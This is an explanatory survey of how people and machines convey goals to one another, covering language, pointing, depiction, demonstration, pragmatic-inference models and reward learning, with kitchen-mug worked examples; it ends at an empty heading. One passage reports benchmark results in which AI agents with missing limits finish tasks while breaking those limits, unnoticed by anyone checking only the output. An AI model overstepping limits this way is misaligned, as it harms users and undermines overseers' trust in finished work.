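# Conveying goals to another agent in a shared environment: language, demonstration, pointing and depiction

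## Goals, channels and common ground

When two agents act in the same place, one often knows something the other needs. A new kitchen assistant may need the cook to say which dish has to go out next, and a robot unloading a dishwasher may need the householder to show it where the plates belong. Researchers in language, gesture, teaching and robotics have each studied parts of the problem of conveying such knowledge. The sender is the agent that has the knowledge, and the receiver is the agent that has to work out what the sender means and act on it. Either may be a person or a machine.

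Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a survey of how AI research could help people and machines work together, describe the easiest version of the situation. Both agents want the same outcome, they have similar background knowledge, nothing limits how much data can pass between them, and each holds some private information that bears on the job. Even then, they argue, communication is not trivial, because the receiver has to be able to interpret the message. (A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may also have reason to mislead, which is a separate difficulty.)

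Suppose a person and a robot are in a kitchen with eight mugs on a shelf, one for each combination of colour (blue or white), size (small or large) and condition (whole or chipped). The person wants coffee in a particular mug. The robot can reach the shelf but does not know which mug she wants.

### Goals, facts and reward functions

The robot may need to learn a goal or a fact. A goal is what the sender wants to come about, such as having the small, blue, undamaged mug on the table. A fact is true of the kitchen regardless of what anyone wants, for instance that this mug is still in the dishwasher. A fact changes what the robot should do only in combination with a goal. Learning that the mug is in the dishwasher helps the robot decide where to go only if it knows which mug the person wants. One sentence can also convey both a fact and a goal. "That one's chipped" states a fact, and it also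 works as a request to swap the mug if both the person and the robot know that the person avoids chipped ones.

Goals come in two forms as well. The simpler is an end state, or a set of acceptable ones ("any whole mug" covers four of the eight). The richer form is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the sender wants it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study a speaker who knows the reward function and a listener who does not, and they write the function as a weighted sum:

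$$R(a, w) = w^{\top}\phi(a)$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which features option $a$ has, and $w$ lists the value of each feature. Suppose the person's weights are +1 for blue, +1 for small and −2 for chipped. Among the whole mugs, the small blue one scores 2, the large blue and small white ones score 1 each, and the large white one scores 0. A chip lowers any mug's score by 2.

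If the small blue whole mug is in the dishwasher, a robot that knows only the end state is stuck, but one that knows the weights brings one of the two mugs that score 1. The weights are harder to convey, though. There are eight mugs to choose among, while three weights, each drawn from the five values −2 to 2 that Sumers and colleagues allow, make 125 possible reward functions. Naming the favourite mug rules out all but the eight functions that make the small blue whole mug the single best choice. Those eight do not all give the same second-best mug. One of them (blue +2, small +2, chipped −1) ranks the *chipped* small blue mug second, which the person with the weights above would rank far lower.

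Senders do not always know their own reward functions, either. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people probably cannot fully state their preferences about broad matters, and may not have adequate conscious access to them. This hardly matters with mugs, but it may matter a good deal with "tidy the kitchen". That is one reason for models called assistance games, in which the receiver learns the reward function while working with the sender.

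### Four channels

In *Using Language* (1996), the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark divided the ways people signal to one another into three methods: describing, indicating and depicting. The division builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's older distinction between three kinds of sign. A symbol stands for something because its users have agreed that it does, an index has a physical connection to its object, and an icon resembles its object.

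Splitting depicting in two yields four channels:

| Channel | Clark's method | Peirce's sign | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | describing | symbol | The person says "the small blue one without the chip" |
| Pointing | indicating | index | She points at the mug |
| Depiction | depicting | icon | She holds her hands a small mug's width apart and mimes a sip |
| Demonstration | depicting | icon | She takes the mug down and puts it on the table |

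The same part of the body can produce different kinds of signal. A thumbs-up is a symbolic gesture because its meaning rests on agreement, and the spoken words "this" and "there" indicate much as a finger does. A more useful difference is that symbols are discrete and icons are graded. "Mug" and "mud" differ by one sound and name unrelated things, whereas holding the hands a little further apart depicts a slightly wider mug.

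Clark counts demonstrations as depictions. In 1996 he used "demonstration" for signalling by resemblance in general, and his later theory treats depictions as scenes that people stage to help others imagine what is depicted. Stanford's *'Depictions' play key role in human communication but they're often overlooked* (2016) gives his examples of tennis coaches who demonstrate a backhand return rather than describe it, and music teachers who correct pupils by playing or singing the passage correctly.

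For conveying goals, it makes sense to separate demonstration from depiction, because a demonstration carries out the task, or an instance of it, and a depiction does not. Suppose a person wants a robot to move a mug from a shelf to a table. To demonstrate, she has to be able to do the task herself, and the robot sees her pick up the actual mug and put it on the table. If she mimes the task instead, the mug stays on the shelf, and she could just as easily mime moving a mug that doesn't exist. The difference can be small, as when a coach demonstrates a stroke by returning a real ball but depicts it by making the same swing without one.

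### Common ground and limited bandwidth

All of these signals depend on common ground, which Dafoe and colleagues define as presumed background knowledge that the participants share. This may be an understanding of the physical world, a vocabulary, or a representation of particular information, such as which mugs are on the shelf. A receiver that does not know the word "blue" cannot understand it, and one that cannot see where a finger is pointing learns little from the gesture. Without any common ground, every signal is meaningless, and more complex messages need more of it.

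Shared knowledge requires more than both agents knowing the same thing. Suppose the person and the robot each noticed yesterday, separately, that the large blue mug has a hairline crack. Neither knows that the other noticed, so the person risks being misunderstood if she asks for "the good blue one". Under the strict definition of common knowledge, each agent knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Dafoe and colleagues think this is too strong for humans and suggest that two or three levels may be enough in practice, which people reach through shortcuts such as eye contact. A simpler and more common failure occurs when the agents see different things. If a cereal box hides one of two blue mugs from the robot's camera, "the blue one" seems ambiguous to the person, who can see both, but clear to the robot.

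Common ground takes effort to build, but it reduces the effort each message takes. Scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, because they have few things to convey under water and a misreading is dangerous. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn and can express anything a spoken language can. Whether a small code or a full language is worth learning depends on how much the agents will have to convey and how often. A private code that takes ten minutes to teach and saves five seconds per request makes up for the teaching time after 120 requests.

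Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries in a given time. Speech has far less of it than the senses, so speakers have to compress what they say. "Let's carry this box into the lounge" replaces a long series of motor instructions for several people. In the kitchen, three words ("small", "blue", "whole") pick out one mug from eight, since each word halves the candidates. A list of joint angles for moving the robot's arm to the same mug would be much longer. Delay, or latency, also limits communication. A signal takes between 3 and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's engineers send the Perseverance rover high-level guidance and let it drive itself.

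### Literal and pragmatic receivers

Compression leaves gaps, which receivers fill in different ways. A literal receiver uses only the fixed meaning of a signal, while a pragmatic receiver also considers why the sender chose that signal over the alternatives. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, used probability theory to model pragmatic reasoning, and their model is now called the Rational Speech Acts model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it as three equations, one for each agent in a chain of reasoning. Below, $s$ is what the sender has in mind, $u$ is the utterance, and $\propto$ means that the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

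The literal receiver, $L_0$, starts from its prior expectations and strikes out whatever the utterance is false of. $T(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if not:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_0}(s)\, T(u,s)$$

The sender, $S_1$, prefers utterances that would lead a literal receiver to the right answer, minus a cost $C(u)$ for the effort of producing them. The number $\alpha$ is the sender's rationality, and the larger it is the more reliably she picks the best utterance:

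$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

The pragmatic receiver, $L_1$, works backwards from the utterance to whatever would have made the sender choose it:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_1}(s)\, P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

The shelf now holds three mugs: small blue, large blue and large white. The sender may say one word out of "blue", "white", "small" and "large". All four words take equal effort, the receiver has no prior favourite, and $\alpha$ is 1, so the sender weights each true word by one over the number of mugs it fits. In this example, she says "blue".

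| Mug | True words (mugs each fits) | Literal receiver | Chance that the sender says "blue" for this mug | Pragmatic receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue | blue (2), small (1) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Large blue | blue (2), large (2) | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Large white | white (1), large (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the small blue mug, "small" is twice as good as "blue", so the sender says "small" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. For the large blue mug, "large" and "blue" are equally good, so she says each half the time. A pragmatic receiver who hears "blue" compares 1/3 with 1/2 and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the small mug and 0.6 to the large one. The receiver favors the large mug because the sender would probably have said "small" if she had wanted the small one.

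This inference is weak and depends on the assumptions behind it. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 increases the probability of the large blue mug from 0.6 to 0.89. If using "small" lowers the sender's utility by $\log 2$ more than using the other words does (perhaps because the robot's microphone tends to miss it), she no longer has a reason to prefer it, and the robot assigns 0.5 to each blue mug. Prior expectations can also outweigh the inference. Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 0.6 to her wanting the small blue mug and 0.2 to each of the others. After hearing "blue", it assigns the small blue mug 0.75 on a literal reading and 0.67 on a pragmatic one. The pragmatic reading shifts belief towards the large blue mug, but the robot still reaches for the small one. Scontras and colleagues make the general point that a listener can draw the pragmatic inference and still believe what it counts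 against.

The model also fails if the receiver makes wrong assumptions about the sender, as Sumers and colleagues warn. If the person names a mug's colour out of habit, whichever blue mug she wants, then "blue" is no evidence about size, and the large and small blue mugs are equally likely. But a robot that assumes $\alpha = 4$ assigns a probability of 89 per cent to the large mug and has little reason to ask. A pragmatic receiver also has no advantage over a literal one for one-word messages when all eight mugs are back on the shelf and "whole" and "chipped" are added to the vocabulary. Every word then fits four mugs and every mug has three true words, so on hearing "blue" both receivers assign a probability of 0.25 to each blue mug.

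### Do receivers reason this way?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, who placed bets on displays of three coloured shapes. Bets by people in the speaker's position correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98, and bets by listeners at 0.99 (0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent). Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, showed that these correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. In about a third of the original items the word fitted only one object, and in about 40 per cent no amount of reasoning could determine which object was meant, as with the eight mugs. Only about 17 per cent had a structure in which pragmatic reasoning favours one object. In their own three experiments, the Rational Speech Acts model did no better than a literal receiver that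 also took account of which object stood out. People in the sender's role chose informative words, but people in the receiver's role rarely took this into account.

An earlier replication they discuss used only solvable displays. After a colour word, 64 per cent of listeners chose the object the model predicts. After a shape word, only 35 per cent did, and the rest chose a more eye-catching object.

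Averages hide large differences between people. Franke and Degen, in *Reasoning in Reference Games* (2016), sorted 51 participants into three depths of reasoning: literal receivers, fully pragmatic ones, and a middle group, the largest, who behave as if the sender picks any true word at random. Both blue mugs have two true words, so a receiver in the middle group who hears "blue" also gives each a probability of 0.5. If "large" is removed from the vocabulary, that receiver does better, because "blue" is then the only true word for the large blue mug and one of two for the small one, which makes the large one twice as likely. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, found the same kind of variation among 254 people. Those with stronger logical reasoning, and those better at reasoning about other minds, drew more of the pragmatic inferences,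 while working memory made no detectable difference.

Receivers' beliefs about the sender also affect how they interpret a message. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) reports such an effect with children and adults as the supposed speakers. In an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg, people took messages literally when they knew that a simple computer program had produced them. So a robot probably shouldn't rely on a person to infer "large" when it says only "blue". Saying "large blue" takes one more word and removes the ambiguity for every kind of receiver.

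Models that process images and text have had trouble as both listeners and speakers. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) had people and openly available models play the listener in games about unfamiliar objects. Without relevant context from earlier rounds, the models did better than chance but substantially worse than the people. As for speakers, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models include unnecessary detail in their descriptions and still often fail to single out the object. To address this, the paper rewards the speaking model for how a simulated listener's gaze moves over the scene as the words arrive. This produced much more concise and better-targeted references than rewarding only the listener's final choice.

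## Telling the other agent what you want

Language suits both instructions and descriptions, and a sender has to choose between them. "Bring me the small blue mug" is an instruction because it names the action. "I hate drinking out of chipped mugs" is a description, which tells a robot something about the person's reward function and leaves the choice of mug to the robot. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow natural-language commands, describes words as more compact and easier to edit than images or video for conveying preferences, relations between objects or safety requirements.

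Whether to instruct or describe depends mostly on how long the receiver must rely on the message. Sumers and colleagues measure this by the horizon, the number of decisions the receiver will make based on one message. A robot that fetches a single mug while the person watches has a horizon of 1. If she then goes out and the robot makes three more choices based on the same message, the horizon is 4.

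### A model of the choice

In their model the receiver sees a few options at each decision and picks one, and the reward is the weighted sum of features from the previous section. A literal receiver treats an instruction as a partial policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and an instruction supplies that rule only for situations in which the named option is available. Elsewhere the receiver picks at random. With $s$ for the set of options on offer and $u$ for the utterance:

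$$\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \text{ names } a \text{ and } a \in s \\ 0 & \text{if } u \text{ names another option in } s \\ 1/|s| & \text{if } u \text{ names nothing in } s \end{cases}$$

A description gives the value of one feature, such as "chipped is −2". The literal receiver discards every reward function that disagrees with it, which leaves 25 of the 125 possible ones in the mug example. It then works out the expected reward of each option under the functions that remain, and favours the options that score highest:

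$$\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u, s) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{w} R(a, w)\, P_{L_0}(w \mid u)\Big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the receiver takes the option it expects to be best. Features that the sender did not mention average out to zero, so a robot told only about chips avoids chipped mugs but has no preference among unchipped ones.

A helpful sender picks the utterance that will earn the most reward per decision over the horizon $H$:

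$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward from the decision both agents face now, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average expected reward over later decisions, whose options the sender can't yet see.

Suppose the person's weights are still +1 for blue, +1 for small and −2 for chipped. Today's shelf holds a small blue mug (worth 2), a large blue mug (worth 1) and a small blue mug with a chip (worth 0). The robot will later choose bowls from a cupboard that holds one for each of the eight combinations of these features, and she values bowls the same way as mugs. "Bring the small blue mug without the chip" earns 2 today. That instruction doesn't cover bowls, so the robot picks them at random and earns an average of 0 per bowl. "Chipped is −2" earns an average of 1.5 today, because the robot can't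 tell which of the two unchipped mugs she prefers. It later earns an average of 1 per bowl, because the robot picks at random from the four unchipped bowls.

| Horizon | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

The instruction earns more at a horizon of 1, and the description earns more from 2 on. In general, the description earns more once $H - 1$ exceeds the instruction's advantage on the current decision divided by the description's advantage on each later one, here 0.5 divided by 1. If the description earned only 0.1 more per later bowl, the horizon would have to be at least 7. A real sender can say both at once, which the model doesn't allow.

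Sumers and colleagues ran the model on a world of nine mushrooms, three colours by three textures. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth nothing. The receiver sees patches of three mushrooms and picks one from each. "Take the spotted green one" names the best mushroom, worth 3, but only a third of the patches contain it. A literal receiver picks at random from the other patches, so it averages 0.75 per patch. If it is told "Green is +2" instead, it averages about 1.28, because 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom.

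The simulated speaker's choice shifts with the horizon. In a patch where the spotted red mushroom is the best available, a short-horizon speaker steers the receiver to that mushroom. At longer horizons the speaker warns against blue, and at the longest it recommends green, which is irrelevant to the patch in view. In an earlier version of the work, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated speakers used only descriptions once the horizon passed 2. That threshold depends on the patches being small. When more options are in view, a single feature picks out the best one less often, so instructions keep their advantage at longer horizons.

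### The mushroom experiment

To test whether people choose this way, Sumers and colleagues asked them to act as foraging guides. They recruited 119 participants online, kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks, and collected 2,772 messages. Each participant advised 28 tourists, picking every message from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Participants could see the first patch on a tourist's route, and the tourist would visit one, two or four patches in total (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). Participants never found out how the tourists did, so they had to judge for themselves what would help.

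They mostly gave instructions at a horizon of 1 and mostly gave descriptions at 2 and 4, and nearly everyone used some of each.

The researchers then fed the messages to several simulated receivers. The literal one followed the rules above. The pragmatic ones inferred the speaker's weights from the choice of message, which requires some idea of the speaker's horizon. One was given the true horizon, two each assumed a fixed horizon, and one inferred the horizon together with the weights, since an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description a long one.

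| Receiver | Reward per later patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message, trial and error only | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes horizon 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes horizon 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The middle column gives the average reward in a random later patch, where a perfect chooser would earn 1.75. Regret is how much less a receiver earns than it would by always taking the best mushroom, when it starts from the message and keeps learning from what it picks. One message from a stranger reduces regret by about a sixth even if the receiver reads it literally, and by a little more if the receiver reasons pragmatically. A receiver that infers the horizon does about as well as one that knows it, and which of the two does very slightly better depends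 on the column.

Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. On average, it raised the later reward from an instruction by 0.42 and lowered the later reward from a description by 0.07. The mugs show how a robot can learn more from an instruction by reasoning this way. All three mugs on the shelf are blue, so a robot that considers why the person chose the small, unchipped one can conclude that she likes small things and dislikes chips, but it learns nothing about colour. It would then choose small, unchipped bowls and earn 1.5 per bowl, more than it earned with the description.

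The loss on descriptions probably has to do with participants' honesty. In the model, a speaker can gain by exaggerating, because the literal receiver is slightly unreliable and a bigger number makes it more decisive. If a patch contains one spotted mushroom, the true statement "spotted is +1" leads the receiver to take it 91 per cent of the time, and "spotted is +2" raises that to more than 99 per cent. Yet participants almost always chose the true statement. The pragmatic receivers assumed that the speaker cared only about reward, so after "+1" they still gave some probability to other values. A receiver that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions at face value would have scored about 0.97, going by the gains and losses just given.

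### Preferences in ordinary sentences

When people aren't choosing from a menu of sentences, they rarely separate instructions from descriptions of what they like. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". This tells a booking assistant which flight to pick, and it also suggests that the customer likes JetBlue. If the flight is also expensive, an assistant that looks only at the choice might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The wording suggests otherwise, because the customer could have said "the expensive one".

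Their model captures this with a speaker who has two aims, getting the right flight now and describing the reward function for later. The chance that this speaker says $u$ is a weighted average:

$$P(u) = \alpha\, N(u) + (1 - \alpha)\, D(u)$$

Here $N(u)$ is the probability that a speaker who cared only about the current booking would say $u$, given the available flights. $D(u)$ is the probability that a speaker who cared only about describing their preferences would say $u$, regardless of which flights are available. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how nearsighted the speaker is, and a high value has much the same effect as a short horizon.

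To get real sentences, the researchers paired up online workers. One worker in each pair had hidden weights on eight flight features, and the other had to book for them from three new flights each round. This produced 2,568 utterances, ranging from "jetblue one" to long lists of likes and dislikes. After each message, the researchers tested how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from three that nobody had discussed. Guessing would score 33 per cent. A version of the model that learned only from the chosen flights scored 52.8 per cent, one that learned only from the wording scored 57.8, and the full model scored 59.1. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would give 60.2.

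A few ordinary sentences were therefore about as informative to the model as knowing three of the eight preferences exactly. This figure is probably somewhat high, because the test used the 91 games in which the two players had communicated best. Wording helped most in the early rounds. As the rounds went on, the choices of flight added more, because people tend to repeat the one or two features they care about most, while each new choice is evidence about all eight.

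*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) had already shown that models could recover reward functions from people's free-form comments in live interaction, and that the best of them came close to human learners. Its results also give reason to be cautious about recorded data, because a neural network that beat a simpler literal model on all the recorded comments only tied with it when each model learned from one person at a time.

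### Stating a fact to get something done

Sometimes the sender names neither an action nor a value. A person who says "the kettle is empty" may want the robot to fill it. A summary of indirect speech acts from the publisher John Benjamins analyses such a remark as a statement through which the speaker also makes a request. The sentence keeps its ordinary meaning, and the request is something the speaker means by saying it. This analysis also explains why only certain sentences work. "Can you reach the salt?" hints at a request by raising one of its conditions, since asking for the salt makes sense only if the hearer can pass it. An empty kettle is likewise a condition for asking someone to fill it.

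To read the remark as a request, the robot has to assume that the person wants something she can't have while the kettle is empty, such as tea. It also has to assume that it can fill the kettle and that she believes it can. And it has to assume that she expects it to recognise all this and has no more likely reason for mentioning the kettle.

Each assumption can fail, which changes how the same words should be interpreted. Suppose she makes the remark 60 per cent of the time when she wants the kettle filled, and 20 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If the robot initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance she wanted it filled, the remark raises the probability to 75 per cent. But if she has just emptied the kettle to descale it, and the robot started from 10 per cent, the remark raises the probability only to 25 per cent, so filling the kettle would more likely undo her work than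 help.

In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the computer scientists Allen and Perrault treated speaking as a kind of action. They saw that a system meant to help someone with a task would have to work out which action an utterance performs.

In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) studied how well robots could manage without understanding indirect requests. Researchers in a nearby room controlled a robot waiter that took such requests literally. In an exchange from IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water From a Robot Waiter*, a customer twice asks whether they can have one water. Both times, the robot says that this is permissible and asks for their order. When the customer says they'll take one water, the robot thanks them for "that interesting prediction".

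A programmer could fix the waiter by storing "Can I have…?" as an idiom for ordering. A list of idioms wouldn't cover the kettle example, because almost any fact can serve as a request in the right circumstances. Recent benchmarks therefore include remarks of this kind. *Robobench* (2025), a test of the models that plan for robots, rewrites explicit commands as everyday comments that imply a need without mentioning the target object.

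### Vague words and missing limits

"Put the mug near the kettle" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a distance. If the person means within 20 centimetres, and the robot counts anything within 50 centimetres along the counter as near, a spot chosen at random will satisfy her 40 per cent of the time. "Left" is worse when the two agents face each other across the counter, since her left is the robot's right. She can avoid these problems by adding a word or two to give a distance or say "on my left". Vague names for objects cause similar trouble. *REI-Bench* (2025) tests for this by replacing an object's name in a household dialogue with looser descriptive wording, so that the robot's planner has to work out which object the speaker means.

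Unstated limits are harder to notice than vague words. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who asks a phone assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing everything carries out the request, but the user may well have wanted emergency contacts to get through.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of gap matters. They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and rewrote each in six ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, they replaced a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary. Five language models attempted every version, including the original, three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only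 if the agent finished the original task and stayed within its original limits.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task (%) | Kept within the limits (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
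| Limits missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation, because the evaluators held agents to limits that nobody had told them about, and the researchers had supplied tools that broke those limits. A careful agent might guess that it should leave someone's credentials alone, but it could hardly guess every rule. The first column should worry a sender. Agents finished the job slightly *more* often when the limits were missing, so someone who inspects only the finished work will see nothing wrong. A missing goal at least shows up as unfinished work. Clarifying questions would also help most with missing goals, whereas agents seldom asked about limits.

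The models that succeed most often with complete instructions don't necessarily cope best with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average when they were incomplete. The order of the models stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated how much complete answers would have helped, so the two models' low ranking isn't simply the result of stopping to ask questions and getting no answer.

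*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports similar results for agents that search for sources and write research reports. Many scores fell when a query lacked just one key detail, and the stronger agents generally lost more points, though they also started with higher scores. The reports answered a somewhat different question without containing more fabricated claims, so a user won't discover the mismatch by checking the citations.

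Nobody can state everything, so the sender must choose what to include. *LHAW* (2026), which removes pieces of information from long tasks to see what goes wrong, scores each piece on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A sender can use the same two criteria. The person needn't tell the robot to bring the mug the right way up, which it will probably guess. If one mug on the shelf belongs to a guest and must stay there, she should say so, since the robot can't see whose mug it is and a mistake would matter.

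### Words that do not reach the action

An instruction can be complete and still fail because the receiver can't connect a word to anything it perceives. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots decline to guess, includes a request that depends on which cup is warm. The image shows several cups but no temperatures, so a good response is to say that the image doesn't show which cup is warm. A sender who knows what the robot can sense can instead identify the cup by a visible feature, such as "the cup next to the sink". A request for "my favourite snack" fails for a different reason, because no sensor would reveal which snack that is.

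Some robots have the information they need but act on something else. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The policies nearly always succeeded with the standard instructions. The researchers then changed only the instruction, naming a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots headed for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Two of the policies also ran on physical robots, where they completed the task with the newly named object 5.8 and 3.3 per cent of the time.

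The policies did register the instructions. Simple classifiers could identify the newly named object from the policies' internal states with high accuracy, and replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered success. Even with the unrelated sentence, though, the policy π0.5 carried out the original task in 64.9 per cent of trials on one set of scenes, down from 98.2 per cent. Robot training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene and make little use of the instruction. For example, a robot may have learned to fetch the blue mug from a familiar shelf without ever using the word "blue".

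Other tests of wording give mixed results. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) compared "pick up the pan" with "pick up the pan by the handle" and found that the extra detail barely changed how often robots succeeded. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), π0.5 was quite sensitive to wording. When told to "put the apple away", it moved its arm at random before eventually turning to the task, and it also did worse with an overly detailed prompt. These findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues if wording affects how well a policy performs its usual task more than it affects which task the policy performs. A sender can therefore rely on adding detail with people, and often with language models, but much less with current robot policies.

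### Instructions that outlive their occasion

A receiver can also follow an instruction for too long. In the mushroom experiment, 57 per cent of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best overall, such as the solid green one. This was often sensible advice for the patch in view, but the literal receiver had to take solid green mushrooms wherever it found them, even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more. The instruction helped it early on but later held it back, and it fell behind the pragmatic receivers.

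Pragmatic receivers can also read too much into an instruction by treating a remark about one case as a general preference. In their earlier simulations, Sumers and colleagues paired a speaker who was thinking only of the current patch with a receiver that assumed a longer horizon. The receiver drew conclusions the speaker never intended and did worse than a literal one. In the experiment with people, the receiver that always assumed a horizon of 4 still beat the literal one comfortably, perhaps because two-thirds of the tourists had more patches to visit.

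Suppose the person in the kitchen asked for the small mug only because she wanted an espresso. She usually prefers large things, so small is worth −1. The robot that inferred a taste for small things now earns −0.5 per bowl, while one that had heard only "chipped is −2" would earn 0. The robot can't infer from "bring the small blue mug without the chip" whether she likes small things in general or just wants a small mug this time. It could infer this from "The small one today, I'm having an espresso", which gives both the scope of the instruction and the reason for it.

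## Showing by demonstration

A demonstration saves the sender from choosing words, but it leaves the same doubt about scope as an instruction does. When the person takes the small, unchipped mug from the shelf of three blue mugs, the robot can see which mug she took but not why she chose it.

### From behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for getting from watched behaviour to a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse version starts with the behaviour and asks which reward functions would explain it. Since people don't always act perfectly, the receiver treats wasteful behaviour as unlikely rather than impossible:

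$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \propto \exp(-\beta \times \text{extra cost})$$

The extra cost is how much worse the behaviour is than the best way of reaching that goal. As before, $\beta$ measures reliability, here the sender's, and a high value means she rarely wastes effort. The receiver multiplies each goal's result by how likely it thought the goal was beforehand, then scales the products to add up to 1. In a task with many steps, it scores each step and multiplies the scores.

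Several goals usually pass this test. Of the 125 reward functions from the mug example, 20 make the small, unchipped mug the single best choice on that shelf. All 20 put a positive value on small and a negative one on chipped, but their values for blue cover the whole range. Goals that fit the choice less well also remain possible. A person with no preferences would take that mug one time in three, and a person with the weights used earlier (+1, +1 and −2) would take it about two times in three if $\beta$ is 1. Seeing this one choice therefore only doubles the odds that the person has those weights rather than no preferences.

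More demonstrations help if the person chooses from different sets of mugs. A choice between a blue mug and an otherwise identical white one would reveal the person's taste in colour, but a tenth choice from the same three blue mugs would not. However many sets the robot sees, it can't learn how strong the preferences are from a person who never errs, because weights of +1, +1 and −1 rank every set of mugs exactly as +2, +2 and −2 do. The robot would need to know that strength to decide how far to walk for a better mug.

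### A detour that separates two mugs

Now suppose there are only two mugs, A and B, and the robot has to fetch the matching saucer before the person's hand arrives. The easiest reach to either mug takes 10 units of effort, and the first half of the movement is the same for both because her arm has to clear the edge of the counter. She wants A, and she can either reach for it directly or swing wide on A's side.

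| Movement so far | Possible goal | Effort spent | Least effort still needed | Extra cost | exp(−extra cost) | Robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Direct | B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Detour | A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Detour | B | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The table is based on the assumptions that $\beta$ is 1, both mugs are equally likely at the start, and the scaling factor left out by the $\propto$ sign is the same for both goals. The detour is a wasteful way to reach either mug, but it is about 7.4 times as likely if she wants A as if she wants the other mug, so it raises the robot's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.88.

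If the robot thinks she moves more carelessly ($\beta$ = 0.5), its belief in A reaches only 0.73. If instead it initially gave A a probability of 0.2, the detour raises that to 0.65. The detour takes her one extra unit of effort and cuts the chance of the wrong saucer from 50 to 12 per cent, so it is worth making if getting the wrong saucer would be worse for her than spending about 2.6 units of effort.

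### Legible motion

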